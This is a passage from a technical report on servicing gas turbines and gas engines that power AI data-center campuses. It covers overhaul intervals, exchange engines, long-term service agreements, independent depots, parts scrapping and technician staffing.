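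Technicians clean parts before much of the inspection, because deposits can hide cracks. They use fluorescent dye to find cracks at the surface, and X-rays or ultrasound to find flaws below it. They measure worn parts against the manufacturer's limits, weld cracks, and strip and renew coatings in furnaces and spray booths. Balancing machines show where a rotor needs more or less weight so that it spins without shaking. Most of these tools would not make sense at a campus that overhauls only a few engines a year.

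The depot tests the engine after overhauling it. GE (2003) tested an LM2500 on natural gas after a 50,000-hour overhaul in Houston, using a facility that can apply a full load. PROENERGY, an American service company, can run overhauled LM6000s at full speed and full load at its Missouri site, according to its *Overhaul Services*. Such a test can expose a problem while the depot's tools and staff are still at hand. MTU, for instance, told LM6000 owners about engines that had vibration and oil-pressure problems on the test stand.

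VBR estimates that a major overhaul costs €1.8 million to €2.5 million for an LM2500 and €3.5 million to €4.5 million for an LM6000. A 30 MW turbine supports computing that brings in about $0.8–1 million a day, based on Pandey and colleagues' estimate of revenue per megawatt. Overhauling an LM2500 therefore costs roughly what the computing earns in two to four days. If the campus has no spare capacity, the length of the outage matters much more than the price of the overhaul.

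A depot needs months to overhaul an engine. PROENERGY (2024) guarantees to finish a major overhaul within 120 days of receiving the engine, and it rents engines to customers who need power in the meantime. Renting means swapping engines twice, once to install the rental and again to put the owner's engine back.

An exchange engine requires only one swap. The owner receives an engine that a depot has already overhauled and gives up the worn one, which the depot repairs for a later customer. GE did this for an LM2500 at a wood-panel factory in Soria, Spain. GE's *Aeroderivative gas turbine repairs and maintenance* reports that the company supplied the engine in four days and that the outage lasted one week instead of the two expected for a standard overhaul. The factory also avoided the cost of a temporary replacement.

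The swap can be even faster when the engine and crew are ready in advance. GE Vernova advertises outages as short as two days for swapping a module or an engine. It also offers major overhauls in less than 50 days through its exchange program, less than half the time PROENERGY guarantees.

The same approach can work for industrial turbines. Solar Turbines' *Gas Turbine Overhaul Solutions* says the company delivers more than 800 exchange engines a year and that about 80% of its customers choose one, partly because their equipment can be running again within two days. Solar will also repair an owner's engine at its factory or send specialists to the site.

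How technicians service an SGT-800 depends on which version the buyer ordered. They maintain the "Classic" version inside its enclosure, while the "Single Lift" version has an optional 48-hour exchange of the core engine, according to Siemens' *Gas turbine SGT-800* (2017). The compressor casing splits vertically, so a technician can replace a single blade at the plant.

Swapping parts between machines complicates record-keeping. After an exchange, the engine and generator differ in age, and a module taken from another engine has its own operating history. GE has therefore updated the LM2500's control software to count hours and starts separately for the compressor, combustor and turbine sections. Staff can reset these counters when they fit a replacement.

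An exchange shortens the outage at the campus, but the depot still has to do the same work on the worn engine. If overhaul and transport take 140 days and each turbine needs an overhaul every 50,000 hours, one spare engine could serve about 15 turbines, but only if the overhauls are evenly spaced. Turbines that start up together and share the load equally come due for overhaul together, so the owner has to open some early or arrange for several exchange engines at once.

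Crusoe's 29 turbines would need an average of about five hot-section replacements and five major overhauls a year if they ran continuously. At VBR's prices, this work would cost €12–19 million a year for nearly 1 GW of capacity.

### Heavy-duty turbines

Crews open a heavy-duty turbine on its foundation because it is too heavy to swap out like a jet engine. Its casing usually splits along a horizontal joint so that a crane can lift off the upper half. After a shutdown, a motor has to keep the rotor turning slowly while it cools, often for a day or more, or the shaft can bend.

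Turbine inspections have three levels, each requiring crews to open more of the machine than the last. In a combustion inspection, technicians remove the fuel nozzles, the combustor liners and the ducts that carry hot gas to the turbine. In a hot gas path inspection, they also lift the turbine casing and take out the stationary vanes and rotating blades. In a major inspection, they open the machine from the air inlet to the exhaust and also inspect the compressor, rotor and bearings. The largest jobs can need several dozen people working in shifts, including crane operators, welders and engineers from the manufacturer.

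For a typical GE 7E, an older heavy-duty turbine, *A Future for Proactive Power Producers* (Paxson, 2016) lists seven days for a combustion inspection, 14 for a hot gas path inspection and 28 for a major inspection. With low-emission combustors, the combustion inspection is due every 12,000 hours.

If such a turbine ran continuously, it would need two combustion inspections, one hot gas path inspection and one major inspection every 48,000 hours, or about five and a half years. It would be out of service for 56 days in that time. Over a similar period, an LM2500 would lose about five days if replacing the hot section took three days and exchanging the engine took two. Even if each of its dozen or so borescope inspections took another day, the total would be less than 20 days.

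A campus also loses more power while a heavy-duty turbine is open. If it relied on a few 7HAs, it would need a lot of spare capacity to cover an outage of one turbine for weeks. With LM2500s, the owner can spread the work over the year and take one small unit out of service at a time.

Good preparation can shorten the work considerably. Engineers from Dubai's electricity and water authority described a major inspection that took only 11 days. This is believed to be the world's fastest for that model of heavy-duty turbine, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *V94/84.2, V94/84.3A Gas Turbines*.

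Missing parts can prolong an outage. According to GE's maintenance guide, a combustion inspection should take two to five days but can take weeks if the plant does not have enough spares on site. A crew may not know which parts it needs until it opens the turbine. If it finds a cracked liner and has no replacement, it has to wait for a repair or a delivery before it can close the turbine.

Many owners avoid this delay by keeping a second set of hot parts. The crew installs the reconditioned set immediately and sends the worn one away for repair. Paxson calls such parts rotables. They can be far cheaper than new ones, and owners with the same turbine model can share a pool or borrow from one another. Depots for aeroderivative engines hold similar stocks. PROENERGY's *Depot Services* lists complete hot sections, low-pressure turbines, compressor blades, pumps and starters among the items the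 company keeps ready for exchange.

### Why some parts end up as scrap

For many hot parts, the manufacturer sets a repair interval and a replacement interval. At the repair interval, the part is removed and restored in a workshop. At the replacement interval, the owner scraps it, even if it looks sound. For example, a blade with a repair interval of 24,000 hours and a replacement interval of 72,000 hours would go to the workshop at 24,000 and 48,000 hours and be scrapped at 72,000. The intervals depend on the part, the turbine model and how the owner has run the turbine.

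Repair can't restore every part to its original condition. A workshop can weld small cracks in many stationary parts, but it may have to reject a blade with a crack in a highly stressed area, because a weld there could fail. Stripping an old coating often removes some of the metal underneath, so repeated stripping can thin the wall. Heat treatment can reverse some of the changes that creep causes inside the metal, but not the cracks that form in the late stages of creep.

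Some parts therefore fail inspection before they reach their replacement interval. Combined Cycle Journal reports that IHI, a Japanese depot operator, examined 30 fuel nozzles from an LM6000 after more than 25,000 hours and found 21 unfit for further use. The engine had started and stopped every day, and IHI had already noticed excessive wear, so a campus turbine on a steady load would probably lose fewer. Parts outside the hot section can fail inspection too. IHI rejected a turbine disc with dents and wear where the blades attach, and considered a corroded fan shaft beyond repair.

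Hot parts may also wear out sooner than the manufacturer expected. On the LM2500+G4, a more powerful version of the LM2500, the rear edges of some first-stage turbine blades have oxidized, especially in engines that inject water to reduce emissions. GE told owners that this could make maintenance necessary sooner and increase the share of blades that depots have to scrap.

The owner usually doesn't know how many parts will fail inspection until the depot has cleaned and measured them. VBR Turbine Partners advises owners to review the scrapped parts before they accept the final report and invoice. Each scrapped part must be replaced with a repaired one from a pool or a new one from a factory. The pool shrinks unless somebody adds new parts. If a fifth of the blades failed inspection at each service, for instance, a pool of 100 would fall to 80 after one service and 64 after the next.

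## How much attention do reciprocating engines need?

A gas engine that runs around the clock needs routine service about every 12 weeks. An LM2500 turbine in the same role goes five or six months between inspections and nearly three years before it needs a new hot section. Most engine jobs are simple enough for a trained mechanic to do at the plant, but there are many of them because each engine is small and a large campus needs hundreds.

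### The service schedule

The table compares high-speed engines, such as the Jenbacher J624 and the Caterpillar G3520, with two medium-speed engines from the Finnish company Wärtsilä. The 34SG burns only gas. The 50DF can also run on fuel oil and is closely related to the gas-only 50SG.

| Job | High-speed engines | Wärtsilä 34SG and 50DF |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and filters | 1,000–2,000 hours, longer with special oil | Gas filters at 4,000 hours, oil according to tests |
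| Ignition | New spark plugs at 2,000–5,000 hours | New injector nozzles at 6,000 hours (50DF) |
| Valves | Wear check at each plug change | Clearance check at 2,000 hours (50DF) |
| Cylinder heads | About 20,000 hours | 18,000 hours (50DF) |
| Pistons and liners | About 40,000 hours | New piston rings at 18,000 hours (50DF) |
| Turbocharger | Replacement at about 40,000 hours | New bearings at 12,000 hours (50DF) or 24,000 (34SG) |
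| Deepest work | Major overhaul at 60,000–80,000 hours | Crankshaft inspection at 48,000 hours (34SG) |

The interval for oil and filters comes from Clarke Energy, which services Jenbacher engines and also does a larger intermediate service at 10,000 hours. The City of Palm Springs, California, arranged maintenance every 2,000 hours for its 1.1 MW Jenbacher. Most of the other high-speed figures come from *Beyond the Owner's Manual* by two Caterpillar managers, Snyder and Devine (2014), which gives typical values for many gas engines. Mining Monthly's *Cat releases new gen set* confirms the 40,000 and 80,000 hours for one version of the G3520. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, expects the J624 and its sister models to run for 60,000 hours before their first major overhaul (INNIO Group, *Jenbacher type 6 Hot & Humid countries*, 2021).

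Engine oil gradually oxidizes in the heat, and in engines that burn pipeline gas, this is the most common reason to change it. To learn how fast the oil ages in a particular engine, Snyder and Devine recommend testing it every 250 hours until the first change. A new plant with 500 engines would have to take more than 300 samples a week. The laboratory also measures iron, chromium and copper in the oil, which reveal abnormal wear without anyone opening the engine.

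Spark plugs wear because each spark erodes the electrodes. The gap between them widens, so the ignition system has to supply a higher voltage. Caterpillar's control software displays this voltage as a percentage. A new plug reads about 25%, and plugs begin to fail above 90%. Mechanics can reset the gap on ordinary plugs to get more hours out of them. The 50DF doesn't need spark plugs to ignite its gas because it injects a little diesel fuel instead.

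Valves strike their seats hundreds of times a minute and slowly sink into them. This narrows the valve clearance, a gap in the mechanism that opens the valves. On a cold Wärtsilä 34SG, the clearance should be 0.7 mm for the intake valves and 1.2 mm for the exhaust valves, according to the manufacturer's manual. If the gap disappears, the valve can't shut fully, and hot gas leaks past and burns the valve. A mechanic resets the gap with hand tools.

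The cylinder heads, which hold the valves, need rebuilding or replacing at about 20,000 hours. Caterpillar calls this a top-end overhaul. In an in-frame overhaul, at about 40,000 hours, mechanics also replace the pistons, connecting rods, cylinder liners, main bearings and turbochargers while the engine block stays in place.

On the 50DF, most of the heavy work comes at 18,000 hours, when the crew overhauls the heads and fits new piston rings. The crew only checks the liners then. Wärtsilä expects the liners to need replacing at 180,000 hours if the engine runs on gas, which is after more than 20 years.

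Wärtsilä allows two days for most services on the 50DF, four days for the service at 12,000 hours and 10 to 25 days for the one at 18,000 hours, with crews working in three shifts. A swing set, which is a stock of overhauled parts ready to install, shortens the 18,000-hour service. If that service took 10 days, the engine would be out of service for about 28 days in every 18,000 running hours, or 78 days over 50,000 hours. An LM2500 would lose fewer than 20 days over 50,000 hours.

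### Which jobs can mechanics do on site?

Mechanics at the plant can do everything up to and including an in-frame overhaul. They need lifting gear, training on the engine model and some special tools. Wärtsilä's tool list for the 34SG includes a 1,000-bar hydraulic pump for tightening and loosening the largest bolts. Some owners do this work without outside technicians, and Clarke Energy's *Maintenance Agreements* describes a parts-only contract for them.

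The manufacturer or an authorized company does the major overhaul of a high-speed engine in its workshop. A crew uncouples the engine from its generator, lifts it out of its building or container and puts it on a truck. At the workshop, specialists check that the bores for the crankshaft and camshaft are still parallel, and recondition the shafts if necessary. Snyder and Devine put the work at 200 to 250 hours for a 16-cylinder engine, so a G3520, with 20 cylinders, would take longer. Clarke Energy can supply a reconditioned engine to run in the meantime. A large medium-speed engine can weigh more than 200 tonnes, so mechanics overhaul it where it stands and send out only the parts that need a workshop.

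The turbocharger needs more specialized attention than the rest of the engine. It works like a small gas turbine. Exhaust gas spins a turbine wheel, which drives a compressor that forces air into the cylinders. The wheels turn so fast that a slight imbalance can ruin the bearings. Trained mechanics can clean a turbocharger, replace its bearings or exchange its rotating core on site, but the rotor normally goes to a workshop for rebuilding and balancing. The J624 compresses its air in two stages, so it has more turbocharger parts to maintain than a single-stage engine.

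The turbocharger may also come from a different manufacturer than the engine. Air Freight News' *Accelleron service agreement supports fast-start power generation in Texas* (2026) describes a five-year contract for 24 turbochargers at a gas-engine plant in Denton. Accelleron, which makes the turbochargers, will supply parts and do the servicing at the plant and in its workshops. The plant runs mainly when demand peaks, so turbochargers on a data center campus would come due for service much sooner.

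### How many people would a 2 GW plant need?

A 2 GW plant needs at least 400 engines of 5 MW each, or 500 with spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Pandey and colleagues use a 500-engine plant to show how using many small units increases maintenance work. An engine that runs continuously needs its 2,000-hour routine service 4.4 times a year (8,760 ÷ 2,000), so 500 such engines would need about 2,200 services a year, or 42 a week.

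As with turbines, the operator can reduce the number of services by rotating which engines run. If 400 engines run at full load while 100 are idle, the plant needs about 1,750 services a year, or 34 a week.

Engines should not run at low load for long, because oil and deposits build up inside them. Owner's manuals generally require operators to return an engine to full load to burn these off after it has run for a certain time at 60% load or less. A campus whose demand halves every night should therefore stop some of its engines instead of running all of them at half power.

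Besides routine services, each engine needs an overhaul every 20,000 hours at Caterpillar's typical intervals. If all 500 engines ran continuously, the plant would need about 110 top-end, 55 in-frame and 55 major overhauls a year, and at least one engine would leave for a workshop every week.

About 30 mechanics could probably do the planned work on site. If two people spent eight hours on each routine service, 2,200 services would take about 35,000 hours of labor, enough to occupy around 20 people full-time. Snyder and Devine allow 24 to 36 hours for a top-end overhaul and 36 to 60 hours for an in-frame overhaul. With three mechanics on each job, these overhauls would require another 8 to 12 people. The plant would need more staff for breakdowns, night shifts and the parts store.

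INNIO's staffing suggests a similar number. INNIO Group's *Maintenance* (2023) counts more than 1,200 certified field technicians, including those of its distributors, and more than 25,000 Jenbacher engines delivered. That is one technician for about 21 engines. At that ratio, a plant with 500 engines would have about 24 technicians. The comparison is rough, because some of the delivered engines are no longer in service, many are smaller than a J624, and some owners use their own mechanics.

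The plant would also need about 21,000 spark plugs a year, even if every plug lasted 5,000 hours, because each of its 500 J624s has 24 cylinders. Snyder and Devine estimate the full cost of maintenance at 0.7 to 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. For 2 GW, that comes to about $120–230 million a year at 2014 prices, or roughly 1% of what the computing would earn.

Turbines need far fewer maintenance visits than reciprocating engines. About 60 LM2500s could supply 2 GW with no backup units, and they would need about 130 borescope inspections, 10 hot-section replacements and 10 major overhauls a year. But the replacements and overhauls require expensive parts that few companies can make. An outage of one turbine also removes 34 MW, or 1.7% of the plant's output, compared with 0.25% for a 5 MW engine.

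Engine parts are easier to replace because most are made of ordinary metals that many foundries and machine shops can work with. Spark plugs are more specialized. INNIO makes Jenbacher plugs at its own factory in Kapfenberg, Austria, according to INNIO Group's *Spare Parts & Consumables* (2023). Other companies also make plugs for many Jenbacher models.

### How long can an engine run without service?

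An engine that nobody services may first run low on oil. A thin film of oil on the cylinder walls burns along with the gas, and modern gas engines typically lose about 0.2 grams per kilowatt-hour this way. At 4.5 MW, that is about a liter an hour. If the engine held 1,000 liters and its protection system stopped it once 300 liters had gone, it would run for about 12 days.

A larger tank with an automatic valve can extend this to months. A reserve of 5,000 liters would last the same engine nearly seven months, provided the tank is full when the crew leaves. A 2 GW plant would burn about 11,000 liters of oil a day, so it would normally need a tanker delivery every two or three days.

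Oil also ages, and adding fresh oil only slows the aging. Caterpillar's *Extended Service Interval (ESI)* describes a kit for generators at telecom sites and other remote places, with a top-up tank, a level valve and a double fuel filter. The kit extends the time between services from 500 to 1,000 hours, or from three to six weeks of continuous running.

Better oil can make a larger difference. A German university had been changing the oil in its Jenbacher J612 every 1,900 hours. After it switched to an oil that INNIO developed with ExxonMobil, the average interval rose to 4,300 hours in a two-year trial, according to Mobil, and INNIO Group later reported intervals of up to 7,000 hours. The engine could then run six to nine months between oil changes instead of 11 weeks. INNIO also describes a small biogas engine in Austria that ran for more than 15,000 hours, or 20 months, on another oil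 without a change. The sellers chose these success stories, and the owners presumably kept topping up the oil and servicing everything else.

Spark plugs also limit how long an engine can run without maintenance. A set that lasts 2,000 hours would wear out after about 12 weeks of continuous running, and one that lasts 5,000 hours would wear out after nearly seven months. INNIO reports the 5,000-hour life for a J624 engine that ran steadily at 3,600 to 4,000 kW at a textile mill in Pakistan. If the crew left when a set was close to wearing out, the engine could start to misfire within weeks.

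A single worn spark plug may not stop the engine, but it can make its cylinder misfire and send unburned gas into the exhaust, where the gas can ignite. If the misfiring continues, the control system typically reduces power or shuts the engine down. Snyder and Devine advise replacing only the failed plug if the others are far from the end of their expected life. When three or more fail within a short time, the whole set is probably worn out, so an engine without a mechanic could soon lose several cylinders.

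With long-life oil, a full reserve tank and new spark plugs, a high-speed engine could plausibly run for six months or more if nothing broke. After that, clogged filters and shrinking valve clearances would become more likely to stop it. The engine may keep running after either service is overdue, because the intervals in owner's manuals are usually cautious. According to Snyder and Devine, the intervals leave a margin for engines in remote places that mechanics seldom visit.

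## Who can service these machines, and how far do owners depend on the manufacturer?

A campus's own staff can do the daily upkeep of a gas plant and, with training, most inspections. The manufacturer often does the more extensive work on a turbine, under a contract that lasts ten years or more. Owners can hire other companies for much of this work, and many do, but those companies still need the manufacturer's repair data and some of its parts.

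### What a long-term service agreement covers

Under a long-term service agreement, the manufacturer or another service company maintains a turbine for a set number of running hours or inspections. The owner pays in regular installments rather than millions of dollars at once whenever the turbine needs a new hot section.

Companies rarely publish these contracts in full, but JEA, the city-owned utility in Jacksonville, Florida, published the terms it wanted for a planned combined-cycle plant of at least 525 MW. Its *Long-Term Service Agreement Specification Term Sheet* is a buyer's opening position, and a manufacturer with a full order book would probably reject parts of it. General Electric International and Tenaska's *Long Term Parts & Long Term Service Contract* (1999) is older, but both sides signed it. It covers six turbines that Tenaska, an American power company, was buying from GE.

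JEA wanted the service company to supply the parts, tools, engineers and labor for every inspection, from the yearly borescope check to the major inspection. After a breakdown, the company would have to respond within four hours, start work within 24 hours and continue day and night. JEA would pay for these repairs unless the company had caused the problem. The contract would last until the second major inspection. If major inspections came every 50,000 operating hours, as on GE's 7HA, the second would come after almost 17 years at JEA's planned maximum of 6,000 hours a year, or after a little over 11 years on a data center turbine running nonstop.

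The owner still needs a permanent crew. JEA's own staff would lubricate and clean the machine, fix small leaks and handle chemicals. During an inspection, JEA would also provide electricians, instrument technicians and a crane and its operator. Tenaska also kept responsibility for routine maintenance and ran the turbines itself.

JEA asked bidders for a fixed fee plus a separate fee for each large inspection. A price index would adjust the fees by no more than 3% a year, so the service company would bear the cost if technicians' wages rose faster. Tenaska agreed to monthly payments that depended on fired hours and starts, both weighted by how much wear they caused.

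The Tenaska contract also assumed that the turbines would never run at peak load, which is above their normal maximum output, or make a fast-loading start. Even one such hour or start would violate the assumptions, so an AI campus with large swings in demand would need to negotiate carefully what counts as normal use.

JEA wanted guarantees on reliability, the length of each inspection, and how much output and efficiency the turbine could lose between inspections. The reliability guarantee was 99%, which would allow a turbine in constant use about 88 hours of forced outages a year. A service company typically loses money if it misses such a target, and the Tenaska contract set the compensation in advance.

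JEA wanted the service company to pay for repairs if a faulty part damaged the rest of the turbine, up to a limit of $2–3 million per event. By Pandey and colleagues' estimate of revenue per megawatt, an AI campus with 525 MW of computing earns that much in three to five hours. Service contracts normally exclude a customer's lost revenue, so a campus has to protect itself with spare machines.

### What the manufacturer can see from a distance

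Most service agreements include remote monitoring. Sensors on the turbine measure temperatures, pressures, speeds and vibration, and the readings are sent to the service company's monitoring center. Engineers there compare each turbine with others of the same model, so they can notice a slow change that looks normal to the staff on site. JEA wanted immediate warnings and a monthly report, and it would own the data.

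Monitoring works well for faults that change a reading. Combined Cycle Journal's *Western Turbine Users (WTUI)*, which covers a 2013 meeting of LM turbine owners, describes broken seals that caused uneven temperature readings and a failing bearing that shed metal into the oil and set off an alarm. But an LM2500 on an oil platform developed a four-inch crack in its casing while its temperature stayed normal and its vibration within limits. Staff found the crack only after a gas detector shut the turbine down.

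Under JEA's terms, the monitoring center would give advice and JEA's operators would decide what to do. Some companies offer to run customers' plants themselves. PROENERGY's *Inspired by Flight* advertises remote operation and complete on-site management. In either case, the controls that keep a turbine running and shut it down in an emergency are at the plant. A turbine can normally keep running if the data link fails, but the owner loses the specialists' warnings.

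### What happens when the contract ends

A planned ending can leave the owner well supplied with parts. JEA wanted every major part to have at least one full inspection interval of life left after the last planned inspection, which is nearly three years of continuous running on a turbine with 25,000-hour intervals. It also wanted the option to buy another full set of parts, which could add almost three more years if someone could install them.

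If the service company suddenly stopped work, some turbines would need service much sooner than others. On a campus whose LM2500s were evenly spread through a 25,000-hour service interval, the average engine would have about 1.4 years left before it needed a new hot section, but some would need one within weeks.

The owner might also have few spare parts in stock. Under JEA's terms, the company could deliver the parts for an inspection as late as 30 days before it began. Worn parts would become the company's property as soon as a crew removed them, so JEA could not count on getting them back after repair.

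If the company failed to meet its obligations, JEA could hire somebody else at the company's expense and buy the company's parts at half the list price. If a war or natural disaster stopped the company from working for more than 90 days, JEA could leave the contract, and neither side would owe a termination payment. These rights would be of little use to JEA if nobody had the parts to sell.

Owners change maintenance providers in ordinary times. Law Insider's *Master Maintenance Services Agreement* covers a group of plants that belonged to the American power producer Calpine. At most of them, the new contractor could take over after the owner ended its agreement with GE, Siemens or another provider, with at least 30 days' notice.

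### Who services which machine

The table shows who usually does the heavy maintenance on each manufacturer's machines. The last column is a rough guide, because independent companies cover some models much better than others.

| Manufacturer | Typical machines | Who usually does the heavy work | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | LM2500, TM2500, LM6000, 7HA | GE service centers and licensed depots for LM engines, GE Vernova crews for the 7HA | PROENERGY for LM engines, several companies for older heavy-duty models |
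| Siemens Energy | SGT-400, SGT-800 | Siemens Energy's crews and workshops | Independent companies, mainly for older models |
| Solar Turbines | Titan 130, 250 and 350 | Solar, mostly by exchanging engines | Independent shops, mainly for older and smaller models |
| Baker Hughes | NovaLT16, Frame 5 | Baker Hughes | Many companies for the Frame 5, few for the NovaLT16 |
| INNIO | Jenbacher J620 and J624 | INNIO and its distributors | Owners' mechanics and independent engine shops |
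| Wärtsilä | 34SG, 50SG | Wärtsilä, mostly at the plant | Owners' mechanics and independent engine shops |

GE Vernova sells complete LM power units but depends on GE Aerospace, the jet-engine maker that kept the old GE's aviation business, to design and build the engines inside them. In its results for late 2025, GE Aerospace listed aeroderivative engines as a business of its own, which it was moving into its defense division.

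In 2019, before GE broke up, its power business agreed to supply TM2500s to Baker Hughes for oil and gas customers. General Electric and Baker Hughes' *TM2500 Supply and Distribution Agreement* (2019) excludes any designs that GE's aviation business owned in the parts it supplied. If GE Aerospace still holds the rights to those designs, GE Vernova would need its consent to license another factory to make the parts.

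The other turbine makers in the table control more of their own designs. Solar Turbines builds, sells and overhauls the Titans itself, so a Titan owner depends on one company for almost everything. Baker Hughes makes the fairly new NovaLT16 industrial turbine and the Frame 5, an old GE design that mechanics around the world know well.

INNIO and its distributors both service Jenbacher engines, and INNIO offers a reliability guarantee in some contracts. One of the largest distributors, Clarke Energy, supports more than 10 GW of installed engines, much of it under long-term service agreements, according to Business Wire. Wärtsilä offers contracts that range from supplying parts to running an entire plant.

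### Firms that own and run the plants

Many AI companies leave maintenance to energy-service firms, which typically own the generators and charge for capacity or electricity. Several of these firms come from the oil and gas industry, where crews have long run engines and turbines in places without a grid.

Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, describes a seven-year contract to supply about 900 MW to a data center. Solaris owns 50.1% of the joint venture for the project, and the customer owns the rest. The customer is evidently xAI, since Solaris keeps equipment yards in Memphis and Southaven. A second contract, for more than 500 MW, is to begin in 2027 and last ten years.

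Solaris has a repair and maintenance facility in Buffalo, Texas, but it gets much of its power equipment from one supplier, probably Solar Turbines. At the end of 2025, Solaris had 468 employees, including those in its oilfield logistics business. A company of this size can inspect turbines and swap engines but would probably send worn engines to the manufacturer for overhaul.

VoltaGrid relies just as heavily on INNIO. It combines Jenbacher engines into 25 MW units (INNIO, 2026) and has ordered 3.8 GW of them in its two largest deals. In May, VoltaGrid announced a $1 billion investment from Blackstone and the oilfield company Halliburton, and said it planned to buy one of its suppliers (Beck, 2026, *Blackstone, Halliburton Plug $1B In Energy Startup VoltaGrid*).

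Kodiak Gas Services, which runs compressors for gas producers, is entering the same market with Baker Hughes turbines. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Baker Hughes Turbines to Back 1.8 GW of Kodiak Distributed Power* (2026) reports that the first order, for about 1 GW by 2030, includes training and spare parts, and that a long-term service agreement may follow. Kodiak's technicians will have to learn two turbine models, the NovaLT16 and the Frame 5.

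An energy-service firm can move mechanics and spare engines between sites, which a company with one campus can't do. But an AI company that rents its power may not employ anyone who can open a turbine. It then needs the service firm's cooperation to keep the plant running, and the manufacturer's as well for more extensive work.

### What can others do without the manufacturer?

Most GE Vernova gas turbines have no long-term service agreement. Medici List, a website that summarizes company filings, reports that about 1,800 of the roughly 7,000 installed turbines have one. Owners of the rest either buy maintenance one job at a time, from GE Vernova or its competitors, or do the work themselves, though they may still use the manufacturer's parts.

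Several companies besides GE can completely overhaul an LM engine, which the industry calls Level 4 work. In early 2014, Combined Cycle Journal listed five independent depots that GE had licensed to do it: TransCanada Turbines, Air New Zealand Gas Turbines, Italy's Avio, Japan's IHI and Germany's MTU. An American data center campus that used one of them might have had to send its engines abroad.

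PROENERGY says it has the only independent Level 4 depot in the world, evidently meaning the only one without a GE license. It also says it has more than 120 LM turbines under contract and keeps $200 million of parts in stock. If GE stopped supporting LM engines, PROENERGY could probably keep overhauling them until it ran out of an essential part. The licensed depots would still have their staff, tools and existing manuals, but they might lose the legal right to use some of GE's repair methods.

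The repair limits in the manufacturer's manual are among the hardest things to replace. An independent engineer can measure worn parts and set new limits, but needs experience with many engines to know which cracks are harmless. One LM2500 owner at the 2013 meeting had sent a set of water-injection nozzles to a contractor, who rejected all of them, but a second contractor passed them all. If the nozzles had needed replacing, new ones ordered through the manufacturer could have taken nine months to arrive.

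Manufacturers also send technical bulletins about faults they have found across a fleet. For example, GE advised LM2500 owners to replace certain rivets with bolts, because loose rivet heads could damage the turbine blades. A crew can make this change at the plant. If the bulletins stopped, owners would still have the old ones and could share news of faults at user meetings, but they would probably take longer to notice new patterns.

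Owners depend only partly on the manufacturer for the control software, which starts the turbine, regulates its fuel and triggers emergency shutdowns. Changing the core logic often requires the manufacturer's help, but a working system can keep running without upgrades. Site technicians can replace a failed circuit card if they have a spare with the right software. Other companies sell complete replacement control systems for common turbines, although installing one takes a lot of engineering work and requires shutting the turbine down.

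Low-emission combustors also need tuning. They burn a lean mixture that is close to making the flame unstable, and a change in air temperature can be enough to do so. A badly tuned turbine may exceed its emission limits or shut down automatically, and pressure pulses from the unstable flame may crack its combustor. JEA wanted a specialist to tune its turbine after every outage and up to twice a year for seasonal changes. Independent specialists can tune many models, and some newer turbines tune themselves.

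An owner that wants to change service providers needs its own copy of the maintenance records. A depot has to know how many hours each critical part has run, and owners of LM engines are responsible for tracking those hours. When three compressor blades broke loose in an LM2500 with 50,000 hours of service, investigators had little information to work with because the engine had no inspection records.

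Owners of new models, such as the 7HA or the Titan 350, probably depend most on the manufacturer. Few worn parts from these machines have reached independent workshops, so other companies have had little chance to study them. By contrast, the LM2500 and the Frame 5 have been in use for decades.

Engine owners can do more of the work themselves than turbine owners can, but they still depend partly on the manufacturer. In a profile that Renaissance Capital published before INNIO's stock market listing, INNIO says it is well placed to win most of the service and parts business for its engines because many critical parts are proprietary. INNIO had reason to stress this to investors, but services did bring in about 48% of its revenue in 2025, according to Renaissance Capital. An owner can buy spark plugs elsewhere but is more likely to need INNIO for the engine's electronic controls.

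### How many people does a plant need?

A large combined-cycle plant typically has 20 to 40 permanent staff, many of them shift workers. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position day and night takes four or five people, and filling three takes 12 to 15. The rest are mostly mechanics, instrument technicians and managers who work days. Some peaking plants have only a few people on site because operators elsewhere start and stop the turbines.

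Planned maintenance of aeroderivative turbines takes little labor at the campus. Crusoe's 29 turbines would need about 64 borescope inspections and ten larger jobs a year. If each inspection takes two people one day, and each larger job takes 12 people, working in two shifts, two or three days, the total is about 430 person-days, or roughly what two people work in a year. The depots that overhaul the worn engines need many more workers.

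The work therefore depends more on having people with the right skills available when needed than on the total number of workers. An electrician can disconnect an engine's cables after a short briefing, but someone with more expertise has to judge whether a crack is safe or work out why a rotor vibrates. GE Vernova lists about 2,000 field engineers for gas and steam turbines, 5,000 craft workers and 600 specialists in running plants. That is one field engineer for every three or four gas turbines in its installed base, not counting the steam turbines these engineers also cover.

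Engines need more mechanics, but still few compared with the existing workforce. At 30 mechanics for every 500 engines, the planned work on VoltaGrid's two large orders would take around 50 people, or about 4% of the certified technicians at INNIO and its distributors. They may be hard to find in West Texas, where oil and gas companies hire people with the same skills.

### Is there a shortage of technicians?

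People in the industry worry about staffing, but there is little evidence of how many technicians are missing. *The Power Sector's New Constraint Isn't Demand—It's Everything Else* (Larson, 2026) lists people, along with politics and prices, as a risk to the power supply. Solaris warns investors that it may not find enough skilled workers or may have to pay them much more, though companies often include such warnings as a precaution.

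Investors also seem to value experienced crews. The Japanese company Kyuden paid $126 million for IHI Power, which operates power plants. Larson (2026), in *Is the Smart Money Buying Operators Rather Than Megawatts?*, sees the purchase as a sign that capital is moving from new plants to companies that run plants.

Training time depends on what a person already knows. An experienced engine mechanic can learn routine service on a new model within weeks or months. Aircraft mechanics and the Navy's gas turbine technicians have a head start with LM engines. Beginners take longer. In the United States, an aircraft mechanic who learns on the job needs at least 18 months of experience to qualify for an engine license. A new field engineer typically spends a year or two in training, then several more years working on outages led by others, before leading a major inspection.

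Retirements add to the demand. Combined Cycle Journal recommended the 2014 LM owners' meeting for new employees replacing recent retirees, and noted that typically a third of the owners' representatives were attending for the first time. The number of turbines is also growing quickly. GE Vernova aimed to produce about 20 GW of gas turbines a year by mid-2026, according to MarketBeat (2026).

New turbines do not need the scarcest specialists right away. An LM2500 that enters continuous service in 2027 will need borescope inspections that year, its first new hot section around 2030 and an overhaul around 2033. Manufacturers and depots could train many of the people for the hot-section work before it is due if they hire them soon.

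## Where do replacement hot-section parts come from, and who else could make them?

New blades and vanes come from a few foundries, most of which also supply jet engine makers. Four groups dominate in the West: Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts and Consolidated Precision Products (CPP) from the United States, and Doncasters from Britain. When new parts run short, owners can get some of what they need from repair workshops, independent part makers and retired machines.

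### From alloy to finished blade

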